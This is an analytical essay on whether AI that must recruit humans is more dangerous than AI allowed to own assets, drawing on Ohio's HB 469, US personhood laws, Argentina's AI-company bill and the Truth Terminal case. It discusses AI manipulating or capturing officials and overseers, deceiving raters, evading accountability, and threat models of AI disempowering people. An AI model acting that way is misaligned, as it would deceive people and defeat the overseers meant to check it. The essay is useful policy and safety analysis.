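# Whether AI selected for recruiting humans is more dangerous than AI that owns assets outright

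## The question and the two positions

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Agents already write software, handle customers and place orders. Under present law they are tools that belong to a person or a company, and they own nothing. Brakel (2026) reports in *Should AIs be people too?* that legislators in several US states have moved to prohibit legal personhood for AI, while Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has raised the idea of "non-human corporations".

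Part of this dispute is about safety. An AI that cannot own anything has to get money, computing power and physical work through people. One view is that this makes it safer, because people can notice what it is doing, refuse, report it and be held responsible in court. The other view is that this restriction favours AI that is good at winning people over, and the same skill may work on the officials and overseers whose job is to keep AI in check. The disagreement is about what people do when an AI asks them for something, and which AI systems spread when asking is the only way to get anything.

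Outright ownership means that an AI system, or a legal entity it runs, holds money or property that the AI can spend without a person's approval, even if people own the entity on paper. An ownership ban is a law or rule that bars AI systems from holding property, so that every asset they use belongs to a person or a human-run organisation. An intermediary is a person who holds assets, signs, pays or acts in the physical world for an AI system, knowingly or not. Recruiting is getting a person to act as an intermediary or advocate by pay, persuasion, attachment, deception or threat.

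### Why an AI with a goal needs resources

An agent needs resources to pursue its goals, which *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) calls the "resource constraint thesis". Whether it runs a vending machine, keeps a warehouse stocked or looks for new drugs, an agent needs money, energy and above all compute, the processing time on chips without which it cannot run. More compute also allows more copies working in parallel, more steps of reasoning and more memory, so an agent can nearly always use more of it. Licences and permissions are resources too, since a good deal of economic activity requires them. An agent has reason to seek resources if it can work out that running out of money would end its task, even if it doesn't care about its own survival.

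The thesis applies most strongly to long, open-ended goals, such as growing a business for a year, which can give an agent a reason to recruit people. An agent summarising a file has no such reason, because it needs only a few seconds of compute that its user has already paid for.

In *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World*, Bhatt, who works on trustworthy AI at Cambridge, describes how agents get stuck when a task involves the physical world. An insurer's agent can open a claim after a minor crash, but the driver has to photograph the dent. Agents also rely on people to take responsibility. OpenAI's shopping agent, Operator, picks the goods and then hands control to the user for payment. Even a rich AI would need someone to take the photograph, but it could hire that person, while an AI without money has to ask a favour, make a promise or find somebody else to pay.

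The two routes to resources, owning assets and working through people, overlap a good deal. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that an AI without any rights could still persuade people to help it, gain resources by making promises, or copy itself across the internet. They also grant that an AI with property could buy influence, much as people do. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Brakel quotes, fears that successful corporations with no human behind them will lobby politicians. Recruiting happens whether or not AI may own property, and a ban on ownership removes the main alternative to it.

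### Selection, which needs no intention

The worry about recruiting is partly about what a single clever AI might do, but mostly about which AI systems become common. Selection happens when developers, investors and users further train, copy, fund or keep the AI variants that do better at something, so those variants' traits spread.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, takes the conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI meets all three fairly easily. There are many models, developers build new ones from the code, data and designs of old ones, and some models find far more users than others.

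Training is the most direct channel of selection. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) names gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its score, as the most salient selection pressure on today's strongest systems. If an agent is scored on closed sales, training will strengthen whatever closes sales. The market is a slower channel, in which companies imitate products that sell, as TikTok's competitors did when they copied its addictive short clips. Users' choices are a third channel and can reward traits that do users no good, which *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls "survival of the most addictive".

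Persuasiveness can spread through any of these channels without anybody asking for it. Hendrycks argues that people rating a model's answers reward what they believe to be right, so a model can score well by saying what its raters expect to hear. An assistant that only appears useful can also win customers.

The AI also doesn't have to be trying to spread. Hendrycks's example from biology is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb to the tip of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats both. The fluke doesn't plan this; flukes that had this effect on ants left more descendants. Similarly, one of two subscription assistants might happen to phrase its goodbyes in a way that makes people feel guilty about cancelling. If it keeps more subscribers and the company bases its next version on it, guilt-inducing goodbyes become normal, though neither the assistant nor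 the company aimed at them.

Hendrycks also predicts that selfish AI will prevail, which is a much stronger claim than that selection occurs. This would require competition strong enough to override the traits developers deliberately build in, and Hendrycks concedes that broad coordination could prevent it. Developers can also select for honesty, if they can measure it and their customers will pay for it.

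Selection also operates when AI systems own assets outright. Arbel and colleagues expect that AI-run companies that hand control to agents with conflicting goals will squander their assets, become unable to pay for compute and die out. If the law lets AI systems own things, selection directly favors skill at earning and keeping money, but if it doesn't, more depends on the people who hold the money.

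### The chokepoint view

A chokepoint is a step that an activity cannot avoid and where someone can stop it. People who think a ban makes AI safer are treating the intermediary as a chokepoint, and that works only if four things are true.

1. The intermediary sees enough of what the AI is doing.
2. The intermediary understands it.
3. The intermediary is willing to refuse or to report it.
4. Somebody with the power to act heeds the refusal or the report.

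Each claim can fail separately, and real cases can show which one does. For example, the first claim in the chain fails when a person helps an AI while believing that the client is human, and the last fails when an employee complains to a regulator that does nothing.

Brakel mainly defends the third claim. As long as AI systems count as tools, the companies that make them are liable for what goes wrong, and people who are liable have a reason to say no. If AI could own property and bear liability, Brakel argues, a firm could set up an AI entity to take the risks the firm would rather not take, and let the entity fail when things went wrong.

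Bhatt gives reasons to doubt the first two claims but takes no side on ownership. Agents tend to ask people for small pieces of information, such as whether a tap is dripping, whether a patient's legs are swollen, or how high the water is under a bridge. A clinician who signs off on a treatment plan exercises authority, but one whom an agent merely prompts to check for a fever is only supplying a reading. A content moderator with too many flagged posts may default to "approve". Liability doesn't obviously fix this, because it can fall on a person who clicked "yes" without really understanding the decision. For that reason, Bhatt would keep liability with the developer.

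Salib and Goldstein go further and argue that rules meant to hold people accountable will fail once AI can operate without human oversight. With Arbel, they add that the responsible person may live outside the court's reach, have no money to pay damages, or have had no practical way to prevent the harm. This is a serious objection to relying on liability alone. It is weaker when the AI cannot take the harmful step until a person signs or pays.

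Refusing and reporting also work quite differently, and the chokepoint view needs to keep them apart. An AI that hears "no" from one person can ask another, so a refusal stops it only where few people could do the job. Reports accumulate. If one person in twenty would report a suspicious request, and an AI approaches twenty people who decide independently, the chance of at least one report is about 64%. An AI that can shop around for a helper therefore gains little from secrecy that depends on everybody it asks. (If it can tell in advance who is likely to report, the arithmetic changes in its favour.)

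### The recruitment view

The opposing view is that a ban produces a more dangerous kind of AI. This view also rests on four claims, which use two more terms. A gatekeeper is a person whose approval an AI system needs, such as an official, an overseer or the maintainer of a software project. Generalization occurs when a trained skill or habit appears in situations unlike those in training.

1. The ban binds: AI systems go on needing resources and cannot easily get round the rule.
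2. Persuasive variants gain from the ban.
3. Their skill generalizes to gatekeepers.
4. The resulting harm exceeds the harm that AI wealth would have done.

Arbel and colleagues, who propose that AI systems hold property through registered companies, defend part of the first claim. They argue that without such companies, sophisticated AI systems with goals their makers did not intend would still want resources and would find less visible ways of getting them. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the related argument that legal rights would give AI systems an incentive to avoid theft, violent rebellion and other antisocial means. Both arguments support the idea that AI systems would still need resources under a ban on ownership. But an AI could get around the ban by stealing compute, without persuading anyone to help, so the arguments don't show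 how much of that need would lead to recruiting.

Hendrycks is the natural defender of the second claim, but the scenario he describes complicates it. Competition there favours agents that manipulate and deceive, yet companies have also given their agents access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Persuasion is therefore an advantage even when agents have access to money. For the recruitment view to hold, persuasive AI must do better under a ban on ownership than it would if AI could own assets.

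The third claim is empirical, and experiments that train models to win people over are its most direct test. It involves two easily confused questions, whether a model that learned to persuade customers can also persuade an inspector, and whether it would try. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to an account of how training shapes an AI's motivations, stresses that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in use, depending on what motivated it. For example, two sales agents could have the same sales record even if one finds out what customers need and the other presses on whatever makes them give in. An inspector who had to deal with both might notice the difference. The follow-up also concedes that the account leaves out the effects of an AI's own reflection and deliberation, so knowing what training rewarded is not enough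 to predict an AI's later conduct.

The kind of persuasion that spreads also matters. Persuasion includes honest argument, which officials hear from applicants every day and often benefit from. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses. The danger, on the recruitment view, is capture, where a gatekeeper or institution serves the interests of the party it is meant to check.

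On the fourth claim, the comparison with AI wealth, the recruitment view gets support from writers who think AI property is fairly safe. One is the blogger guive, who argues in *The case for AI property rights* that an AI with wages and savings has a stake in the legal order that protects them. Even an AI that wanted nothing but paperclips could work, invest and buy paperclips, and a revolt would put all of that at risk. guive says the argument fails if one AI gets so far ahead of everyone else that it has nobody to fear, if AI systems coordinate so well that they no longer need property law, or if they band together as AIs against humans.

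Salib and Goldstein think property could make matters worse if an AI used its wealth to become so strong that it no longer had anything to lose from fighting people or to gain from trading with them. They consider this the less likely outcome. In their model, an AI that is strong enough to threaten people but not yet that strong is almost certain to try to disempower them if it has no rights. If it has rights, it gains more from peaceful trade than from an attack, so property makes conflict less likely. At worst, property delays a conflict that would have happened anyway, and it adds to the danger only if the delay makes that conflict more harmful to people. Someone who doubts that conflict is the default has much more reason to fear AI wealth.

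### An invented example with two variants

This example uses made-up numbers only to separate two things that proponents of the recruitment view tend to merge. It compares two variants of an AI system. The "earner" is good at producing what people will pay for, and the "persuader" is good at getting people to help it. Each starts with one unit of resources and reinvests everything for 20 rounds, so a variant that grows at a rate *g* per round ends with (1 + *g*)²⁰ units.

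When AI can own assets, the earner grows 20% a round and the persuader 10%. Under a ban, the earner cannot keep what it earns, so its growth falls to 5%, while people pass more to the persuader, whose growth rises to 15%. A strict ban is also enforced against the intermediaries, which limits the persuader's growth to 8%.

| Rule | Earner, growth per round | Persuader, growth per round | Earner at the end | Persuader at the end | Total | Persuader's share |
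| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ownership | 20% | 10% | 38.3 | 6.7 | 45.1 | 15% |
| Ban | 5% | 15% | 2.7 | 16.4 | 19.0 | 86% |
| Strict ban | 5% | 8% | 2.7 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 64% |

The ordinary ban cuts the total from 45 units to 19 but more than doubles what the persuader has. The persuader gains 9.6 units and the earner loses 35.7. If harm rises in proportion to resources, the ban increases total harm only when a unit does more than about 3.7 times as much harm in the persuader's hands as in the earner's. The recruitment view's fourth claim is, in effect, that the real harm ratio is above the real threshold, whatever those values are.

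Under the strict ban, the persuader still has the larger share, 64%, but it has 4.7 units instead of the 6.7 it would have had with ownership. The earner also has less. If harm is counted this way, the strict ban reduces it no matter how dangerous one thinks the persuader is.

A shift in shares, then, does not by itself show greater danger. With the earner at 5%, a persuader that lost 3% of its resources every round would finish with about half a unit, yet its share would be 17%, higher than under ownership.

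Shares matter when the total is fixed, as when a developer can release only one flagship model and must choose among variants. Measuring growth this way also counts only resources and treats each variant's skill as constant. A persuader with 4.7 units that can talk an official into lifting the ban is worth much more than 4.7 units, and its chance of doing so depends on whether skill with customers carries over to gatekeepers.

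## Laws that forbid or allow AI ownership

The invented example assumed a ban that actually prevents an AI from controlling money. Laws so far mostly do less. They determine who legally owns an asset but not who decides what happens to it. Four American states have laws denying that AI can be a person, a bill in Ohio deals directly with AI and property, and Argentina's government wants to let AI-run companies hold their own assets.

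Legal personhood is the ability to have rights and duties in law. Brakel, who writes for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the dangers of AI, distinguishes a thin kind from a thick kind. Companies have the thin kind, which lets them own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. Human citizens have the thick kind, which adds political rights such as the vote. An AI would need only the thin kind to have a bank account, so ownership is a much narrower question than whether AI should have a citizen's rights.

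### Ohio's House Bill 469

Representative Claggett introduced *H. B. No. 469* in the Ohio General Assembly in September 2025. The bill defines AI as any software or machine that can simulate humanlike functions, such as learning or problem solving, and produces its outputs by computation. This definition covers far more than language models and would probably include a chess program.

The bill's property section has two parts. The first bars legal recognition of any AI system as an entity capable of "owning, controlling, or holding title to" property, including land, intellectual property, financial accounts and digital assets. The second assigns whatever an AI generates or manages to the person responsible for its development, deployment or operation. A different party may well be responsible for each, and the bill has no rule for choosing among them. If a shopkeeper runs an agent that a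 small firm built on a large company's model, all three could claim the agent's profits and disown its debts.

Company office is also out of reach. An AI cannot serve as an officer, director or manager of a corporation, partnership or other legal entity, and any such appointment is void. Behind both prohibitions is a general one, that no AI system may have any form of legal personhood. (The bill also declares all AI systems nonsentient and voids any marriage to one, neither of which has much to do with property.)

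Liability for harm falls on the owner, or on the user who "directed or employed" the AI. The unusually broad definition of "owner" covers anyone who creates, controls, deploys or operates the system or otherwise has authority over it. Developers and manufacturers may also be liable, but only for defects in design, construction or instructions, as with any faulty product. They are not liable for a user's misuse unless they were negligent or the design was defective. These clauses are hard to reconcile, because a developer "creates" the system and is therefore also an owner. A court would have to decide whether a developer is liable as an owner for harms that the developer clause excuses.

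The AI can never be liable, and any attempt to hold it liable is void. Owners must keep "proper oversight and control measures" over systems that could affect people's welfare, property or public safety, and a failure to supervise may count as negligence. Owners or developers must promptly notify the authorities of any death, serious injury or major property damage. Labelling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" does not by itself excuse anyone from liability.

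The bill also deals with the disposable shell companies that Brakel worries about. A victim can hold the parent company liable by showing that somebody deliberately underfunded a subsidiary to avoid paying damages, that the corporate structure served to hide or deflect liability, or that the parent controlled the key decisions while using layers of companies to shield itself. In *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, the summary by the legislature's research staff, Strohacker (2025) reads these as the only grounds on which a parent can be liable, so the victim has to prove one of them. A parent that gave its subsidiary a substantial sum, but far too little to cover a catastrophe, and then left it alone would probably not be liable.

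### What the Ohio bill leaves open

The bill does not stop a person from holding assets and doing whatever an AI recommends. Suppose a woman in Columbus puts $50,000 in an account in her own name, asks an AI every morning what to do with it and follows the advice. She legally owns the money, she is the AI's user, and she is liable if somebody gets hurt. The bill does not require her to think about the advice before following it. A company director could also follow an AI's advice on every decision without the AI holding any office.

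She could probably also give the AI her password. The property clause denies AI systems legal recognition, but it doesn't make it an offence to let software operate an account, and the bill contains no fines or criminal penalties. The word "controlling" might support a stricter reading, but the clause denies that AI systems are *legal entities capable of* controlling property, and an agent doesn't need to be a legal entity to use a password. The duty of oversight comes closest to requiring a person to approve what the AI spends, but it serves mainly as a ground for suing the owner afterwards.

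An Ohio company could therefore let an agent run its business and spend from its account without anyone's approval. People would legally own everything, but for safety purposes this is the same as the AI owning it outright. This is a problem for both views of the ban, which assume that an AI without property has to keep relying on people. This AI would need a person only once, to set up the account, and requiring human help once protects much less than requiring it for every payment. An AI that already has a company card also gains little from persuading people, which weakens the recruitment view's prediction about persuasive variants.

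The bill's liability rules also don't cover the people an AI would recruit. A stranger whom an agent pays to collect a parcel has no authority over the agent, so is not its owner, and did not direct or employ it, so is probably not its user. Other law may apply to such helpers, but this bill gives them no new reason to refuse. It pressures owners to supervise their agents, which makes sense if the owner is present and paying attention.

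Someone might anonymously release an agent that holds the key to a cryptocurrency wallet. Ohio law would then assign the coins to a person nobody can identify and void any claim against the AI itself, so a victim might find it harder to get compensation than if the law had recognised the AI's assets.

The bill was still pending in mid-2026. It will lapse with the current General Assembly at the end of the year unless it passes first.

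### Four state laws, none with a rule on AI property

Idaho passed the first American law against AI personhood in 2022. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, and Tennessee joined them in 2026.

| State | Year | What the law does | Rule on AI owning property |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Idaho | 2022 | Denies personhood to AI, along with animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects | None |
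| North Dakota | 2023 | Leaves AI and similar categories out of the legal definition of "person" | None |
| Utah | 2024 | Bars government bodies from granting or recognising personhood in AI and ten other categories | None |
| Tennessee | 2026 | Leaves AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines out of the definition of "person" | None |
| Ohio (bill) | Introduced 2025 | Denies personhood, company office and liability to AI | AI cannot own, control or hold title to property |

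Utah's list mentions property only in naming real property as one of the things that cannot be a person. All four laws bar AI ownership indirectly, because only a person can hold title and AI is not a person. AI already could not hold title before these laws passed, but they add a barrier against a court or an agency deciding otherwise later.

Tennessee's bill is now law, although The Regulatory Review still lists it as pending. The Senate passed it on 6 April 2026 and the House on 8 April, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy's *SB 837* (2025). The tracker's page for the companion House bill, *HB 849* (FastDemocracy, 2025), shows it becoming Public Chapter 781 on 28 April. The law firm Orrick dates it to 23 April, probably because the governor signed it that day, before the secretary of state numbered it.

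The Tennessee law covers less than its sponsors complained about. In the Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the sponsors pointed to a robot that a large international company had appointed as chief executive, and to a candidate in Wyoming who tried to run an AI system for office. The original bill excluded AI from the definitions of "person", "life" and "natural person", but the enacted version changes only the definition of "person". It has no clause like Ohio's on holding company office, though the new definition might matter where another statute requires an officer to be a person. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 837* keeps corporations, firms, companies and associations within the definition, so a Tennessee company with human owners is still a person even if an AI makes all its decisions.

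Legislators were mostly concerned with issues other than AI acquiring wealth. Bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copy Utah's eleven categories, which include weather and astronomical objects. The Washington bill came three months after voters in Everett gave a river legal rights, and its sponsor was responding to what he called a "radical, anti-development agenda". Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Its sponsor wanted to keep companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI", which is close to Brakel's concern about liability. In a June 2026 poll that Brakel cites, 77% of registered voters wanted AI always to remain a tool under human control, while 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood.

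The Regulatory Review objects that the laws have no expiry date and no procedure for reconsidering the question, and proposes that they expire after ten years unless legislators renew them. Its argument is about consciousness, but it applies to ownership too. A rule that does no harm while people use AI systems as tools might have quite different effects once some of them operate for months without supervision.

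### Argentina's bill for AI-run companies

El Cronista explains that current Argentine company law assumes there are people behind every company, directly or through another company that people represent. In May 2026 the government sent Congress a bill to replace that 1972 law. The bill's main advocate is the deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger. Milei presented the idea to the world on 3 June in a *Financial Times* article headed "Argentina Invites AI to Free Itself". According to RealClearWorld's *Milei's AI Gamble* (2026), he hoped in the article that Buenos Aires would be for AI "what Amsterdam was for the age of sail".

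According to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), such a company could hold assets and sign contracts in its own name, and human shareholders would be optional.

Press coverage tends to run together two forms of company in the bill. In an automated company, algorithms or AI agents take the decisions and do the daily work. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, lives on a blockchain, a digital ledger that many computers keep jointly. Its members hold tokens instead of shares, and programs known as smart contracts carry out its rules. The well-known requirements for human involvement belong to the DAO form:

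- **A legal representative** has to bind the organisation to any act that needs a person's signature. The draft requires human beings in its managing body and puts their appointment and removal on the public register.
- **A promoter** sets the organisation up and answers without limit for its obligations at formation.
- **A compliance officer** is necessary wherever money-laundering rules apply. One of the representatives takes on this job, so the same person may fill two roles.

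These people are a weaker safeguard than they appear. The promoter's liability is unlimited in amount, but it ends once the organisation is properly registered and takes over the obligations. The managers are liable for deliberate wrongdoing, abusing their powers, and breaking the law or their instructions. If the software causes harm and no manager did anything wrong, only the organisation's assets are available for compensation. The representative is a check only on acts that need a signature, and an AI that pays for computing power in cryptocurrency may never need one.

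The record-keeping rules may do more for safety. A DAO may sell its tokens only to members it has already identified, and its accounts must be publicly verifiable, so that anyone can reconstruct what it owned at an earlier date. Nobody can see nearly as much of an agent working from its user's bank account. This difference supports the argument by Arbel and colleagues that registered AI property would be easier to watch than property an AI holds through informal helpers, as long as the AI keeps its money in assets the register covers.

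Pollio (2026), in *Milei looks to lay the foundations to create 'non-human companies'*, quotes the lawyer Pablo Serdán, who reads Milei's bill on automated companies as giving an AI agent its own legal entity "without requiring a human behind it". Serdán objects that a victim can collect only up to the value of the company's assets, and that nobody can be disqualified or imprisoned. He also objects that the bill protects the company's code from inspection except by court order, so a victim has to sue before finding out what went wrong. Other lawyers cited by The Next Web think a "human floor" remains, because a director who configures or supervises an AI system is answerable for what it does. Both readings could be right, since Serdán is describing a company with no director to hold liable.

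The government has since made concessions on this. *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (Ybarra, 2026) reported that Sturzenegger told senators in June there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe. Critics kept raising liability, state control and money laundering. On 20 August, *Reformar las reformas* (El Día, 2026) reported that Patricia Bullrich, who leads the ruling bloc in the Senate, had promised to make responsibility for automated companies much firmer. Every such company would need a responsible person able to control its automated systems, which would rule out a company with no human participation.

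Bullrich spoke of flesh-and-blood people, but the change El Día describes would also accept a legal person, meaning another company. Unless the final wording requires a human somewhere in the chain, one company could vouch for another. A separate bill in the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, also provides for automated companies, and its headings include human responsibility and the identification of the real owners.

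The government's bill was in a Senate committee in late August. A month later, the news agency EFE still described it as a bill in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026). As of early December 2026, there is no sign that either house has passed it, so no company of this kind exists under Argentine law.

### Harari against Milei

Harari answered Milei in the *Financial Times* on 8 June. AI companies would presumably get the same rights as ordinary companies, and *Argentina's AI chief executives are a scary thought* (The Irish Times, 2026) lists the ones Harari had in mind: owning assets, trading internationally, taking people to court and donating to political campaigns. La Nación (2026) also quotes Harari as saying that such companies could become expert at finding legal loopholes and would be hard to deter. Milei had compared the plan to the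 founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602. Harari replied that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and went on to rule the region as a private empire.

Milei replied in full ten days later in *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Oficina del Presidente Javier Milei, 2026). Its central claim is that a legal entity has a net worth, so someone cheated by an AI has something to claim against. If AI-run firms are riskier than others, Milei argues, victims have a greater need for those identifiable assets, which strengthens the case for personhood. He adds that people exploit loopholes too, and that the corporation was not abolished after Enron.

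Owning assets gives an AI-run company a reason to avoid causing damage, but the strength of that reason depends on how much it owns. Suppose a company with $1 million has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 million of damage. The expected damage is $1 million a year, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $10,000. A precaution that costs $50,000 a year and halves the risk would save other people about $500,000 a year but save the company only $5,000, so a company that considers only its own finances won't buy it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It affects human-run companies too, but their managers may also lose their careers or go to prison. Requiring insurance or a minimum level of capital would help, whether the manager is a human or an AI.

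Under a rule like Ohio's, where the owner or user pays, the alternative to a claim against the AI company's assets is a claim against that owner or user, not the "no protection at all" that Milei describes. If a firm worth $500 million deploys the agent and is liable as its owner, the victims can recover the full $100 million. If the firm deploys it through a subsidiary with few assets, they may recover only $1 million unless they can prove one of the grounds for holding the parent liable. If the agent's owner is unknown or abroad, they may get nothing, and Milei's entity with $1 million is better. So personhood helps victims mainly where no solvent person is responsible, and hurts them where it lets a solvent person avoid liability. The second kind of case is surely much more common today, when nearly all agents belong to identifiable firms and users. That could change if many agents run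 without an owner.

Harari and Milei also disagree about whether punishment works on AI. Harari argued that an AI cannot go to prison, and also that it would do anything to avoid bankruptcy, which would be like death to it. Milei sees a contradiction, because he thinks an AI with so much at stake would keep strictly within the law and might well be more cautious than a human executive.

But Harari's two statements are compatible. An AI that cares only about avoiding bankruptcy has reason to avoid only ruinous penalties, so it would break any law whose expected fine was smaller than the profit. It would also have a strong reason to hide a violation that might ruin it. And bankruptcy may not threaten the AI. Brakel points out that AI systems can be copied by the thousand, so the model that ran a failed company can be running others the next morning. Brakel also doubts that anyone knows whether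 taking an AI's money, or threatening to switch it off, deters it as a fine or prison deters a person. Milei concedes that nobody knows for sure how cautious AI firms would be, though he thinks they would probably take fewer risks than people do. Experiments could help answer both questions.

Milei also promises that AI companies would face the same penalties as companies whose human managers do wrong. Serdán's point about criminal law weakens this promise, since for most crimes Argentine courts punish the people responsible rather than the company. Corruption is an exception, because a 2017 law lets courts penalise a company itself for bribing officials. An AI company that paid a bribe could therefore at least be fined or dissolved.

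### Buying influence over officials

The powers that worry Harari are mostly lawful. A company can hire lobbyists, pay for research, sue a regulator and, in Argentina since 2019, donate to election campaigns. In the United States, the Supreme Court decided in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) that companies may spend without limit on political advertising if they act independently of the candidates. Brakel describes thin personhood as stopping well short of free speech. American companies have a fuller personhood than that, so a law that gave AI systems only the rights of a company could still give them a large say in politics.

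An AI that owned property could buy influence without being persuasive itself, because it could hire persuasive people. Anyone who argues that AI selected for recruiting humans is more dangerous than AI that owns assets has to account for this risk. A ban on AI ownership doesn't remove the risk that a persuasive AI will win over an official, but allowing ownership adds the risk that an AI will pay a human lobbyist to influence the same official.

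Copying makes the problem worse. A limit on what each donor may give works because new donors are hard to create, but if one AI system can set up a thousand companies, each can give the maximum. Argentina's lower-house bill combines automated companies with registration within 24 hours, which would help entrepreneurs but also make it easier to create many donors quickly. Counting all companies controlled by one model as a single donor might solve this, but the authorities would need to know which model runs which company.

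Milei expects AI to make starting a business cheaper, which would create more and smaller firms, and thinks competition will keep them all weak. But many small companies could still act together if copies of the same model run them, so the number of companies doesn't show how widely power is spread. The reply also correctly amends Harari's history by pointing out that the Dutch East India Company had an army and the right to make treaties because the Dutch state granted them. The danger then lies in the relationship between a rich company and a government willing to give it privileges. An AI company could gain power without conquest if officials gave it a licence, an exemption or a monopoly.

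A ban on AI ownership would not entirely prevent AI from influencing political spending, because human owners can already use an AI to plan their lobbying and can donate where it advises. But under a ban, a person has to agree to spend the money, and journalists or prosecutors can ask that person why. Brakel would also deny AI the standing to sue, fearing that AI systems with legal rights would challenge even modest safeguards in court, such as rules on labelling AI-made content. A human-owned company can bring the same lawsuit, but only if a person is willing to put their name to it.

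Harari's argument that no person would be accountable is therefore the stronger of the two on political influence, while Milei's argument about assets is strongest for victims of an AI with no traceable owner. Those who consider recruitment the greater danger could also reply to Harari that the owner whose consent the ban requires is another person the AI could win over. How easily it could do so depends on how people treat requests from AI they use every day, which neither man discusses.

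### Laws that have yet to meet an autonomous AI

The Next Web notes that no jurisdiction has tested Milei's argument on AI companies operating at scale. The American laws are also untested on capable autonomous AI. The Regulatory Review mentions only one court challenge, which the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights organisation, brought against Utah's law. It concerns the separation of powers between legislature and courts.

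Comparing AI behaviour before and after these laws would reveal very little, since AI systems owned nothing at either time. Comparing states would also reveal very little, because an agent used in Idaho may have its model, servers and bank account elsewhere. In 2021 Wyoming passed a law to attract DAOs, while Ohio's bill defines a "person" by Ohio law and doesn't specifically address AI-run companies from elsewhere.

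The American texts address responsibility for harm and, in several states, consciousness or the rights of nature, which shows what dangers their drafters had in mind. None of the four laws, nor Ohio's bill, contains a rule on AI that recruits people, and none penalises a person who acts as a front for an AI. They differ greatly from the strict ban in the invented example, which had its effect through enforcement against intermediaries. Someone who believes that intermediaries make AI safer should want a law that requires a person to approve important payments and makes that person answer for them. Ohio's proposed duty of oversight is a vague start on this.

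If Argentina passes its bill, researchers will be able to study AI-run companies that have their own money. They could record how often those companies hire people, approach officials or hide what they are doing, and compare them with similar agents that work through human owners. The two groups may differ from the start, though, because firms that dislike supervision have the most reason to register in Argentina. A fairer test would give the same model the same task twice, once with a budget it can spend freely and once with a person who must approve each payment.

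## AI systems that ran businesses and handled money

Some AI systems have already controlled money, or come close to it, without any change in the law. They include a chatbot that attracted a large amount of cryptocurrency, several real shops managed by AI agents, and a simulated vending-machine business used to test new models. None of these systems legally owned anything, because a person, a company or a foundation always held title. The cases show what AI does when it controls or attracts money, but are only indirect evidence of what it would do as an owner.

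### Truth Terminal and its bitcoin

Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and independent researcher from Wellington, New Zealand, built the chatbot Truth Terminal. He gave it an account on the social network X on 17 June 2024, according to Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*, and it was soon posting crude jokes and claiming to be sentient. Three weeks later it was negotiating with Marc Andreessen, a billionaire venture capitalist who had noticed its posts.

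The bot asked for its own processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for "AI tunings", and $20,000 to $30,000 in reserve in case it could no longer earn money. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reports that Andreessen accepted the terms and sent $50,000 in bitcoin. The bot had also told him that it planned to launch a token, a tradable digital coin, that only people who had interacted with the bot enough could buy. After that, users began "farming" interactions with it, presumably to qualify, according to The Defiant's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts Its Own Memecoin*.

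Most of the money came in October, when somebody else launched a memecoin (a cryptocurrency based on an internet joke) called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, inspired by the bot's posts. The bot endorsed the coin, and its market value reached $450 million. Many traders believed that an AI had created the coin, but Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* corrected this. At their peak, the wallets linked to the bot and to Ayrey were together worth up to $66 million, according to *AI bot becomes crypto millionaire and demands to be recognized as human*.

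Whoever has the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend what is in it, and Ayrey had the key to the bot's wallet. In a statement carried by ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, he said that he managed the wallet, would move it to a trust or something similar, and would leave its holdings alone until there was a transparent way to govern them. Ayrey later sold the bot's holdings of another memecoin, Fartcoin. Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* that he sold them privately, on the condition that the tokens be "held responsibly".

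The legal arrangement that followed was a non-profit foundation called the Truth Collective, set up in early 2025. According to dev.ua, its job is to manage the bot's cryptocurrency and intellectual property until AI systems can own property and pay taxes. A foundation run by people would probably satisfy even Ohio's bill. But Ayrey asks the bot what it wants and then tries to do it, according to a BBC profile, *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025). If the foundation's managers always did the same, the bot would have most of the control an owner has. Custody would then differ from ownership only to the extent that the managers were willing to refuse the bot's requests.

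Truth Terminal got rich by attracting people while a person, Andy Ayrey, kept the keys, which is roughly what the recruitment view expects of an AI that can't own anything. Ayrey was a chokepoint, since the coins could not move without him, but he was a poor choice to keep the AI in check because he was fond of it and gained from its popularity. He was also its first recruit. In the Collective Intelligence Project interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he said the model had persuaded him to act on its behalf "through the sheer force of its humor and stickiness". He also held 1.25 million GOAT that other people had given him, though he said he had not traded since the hype began.

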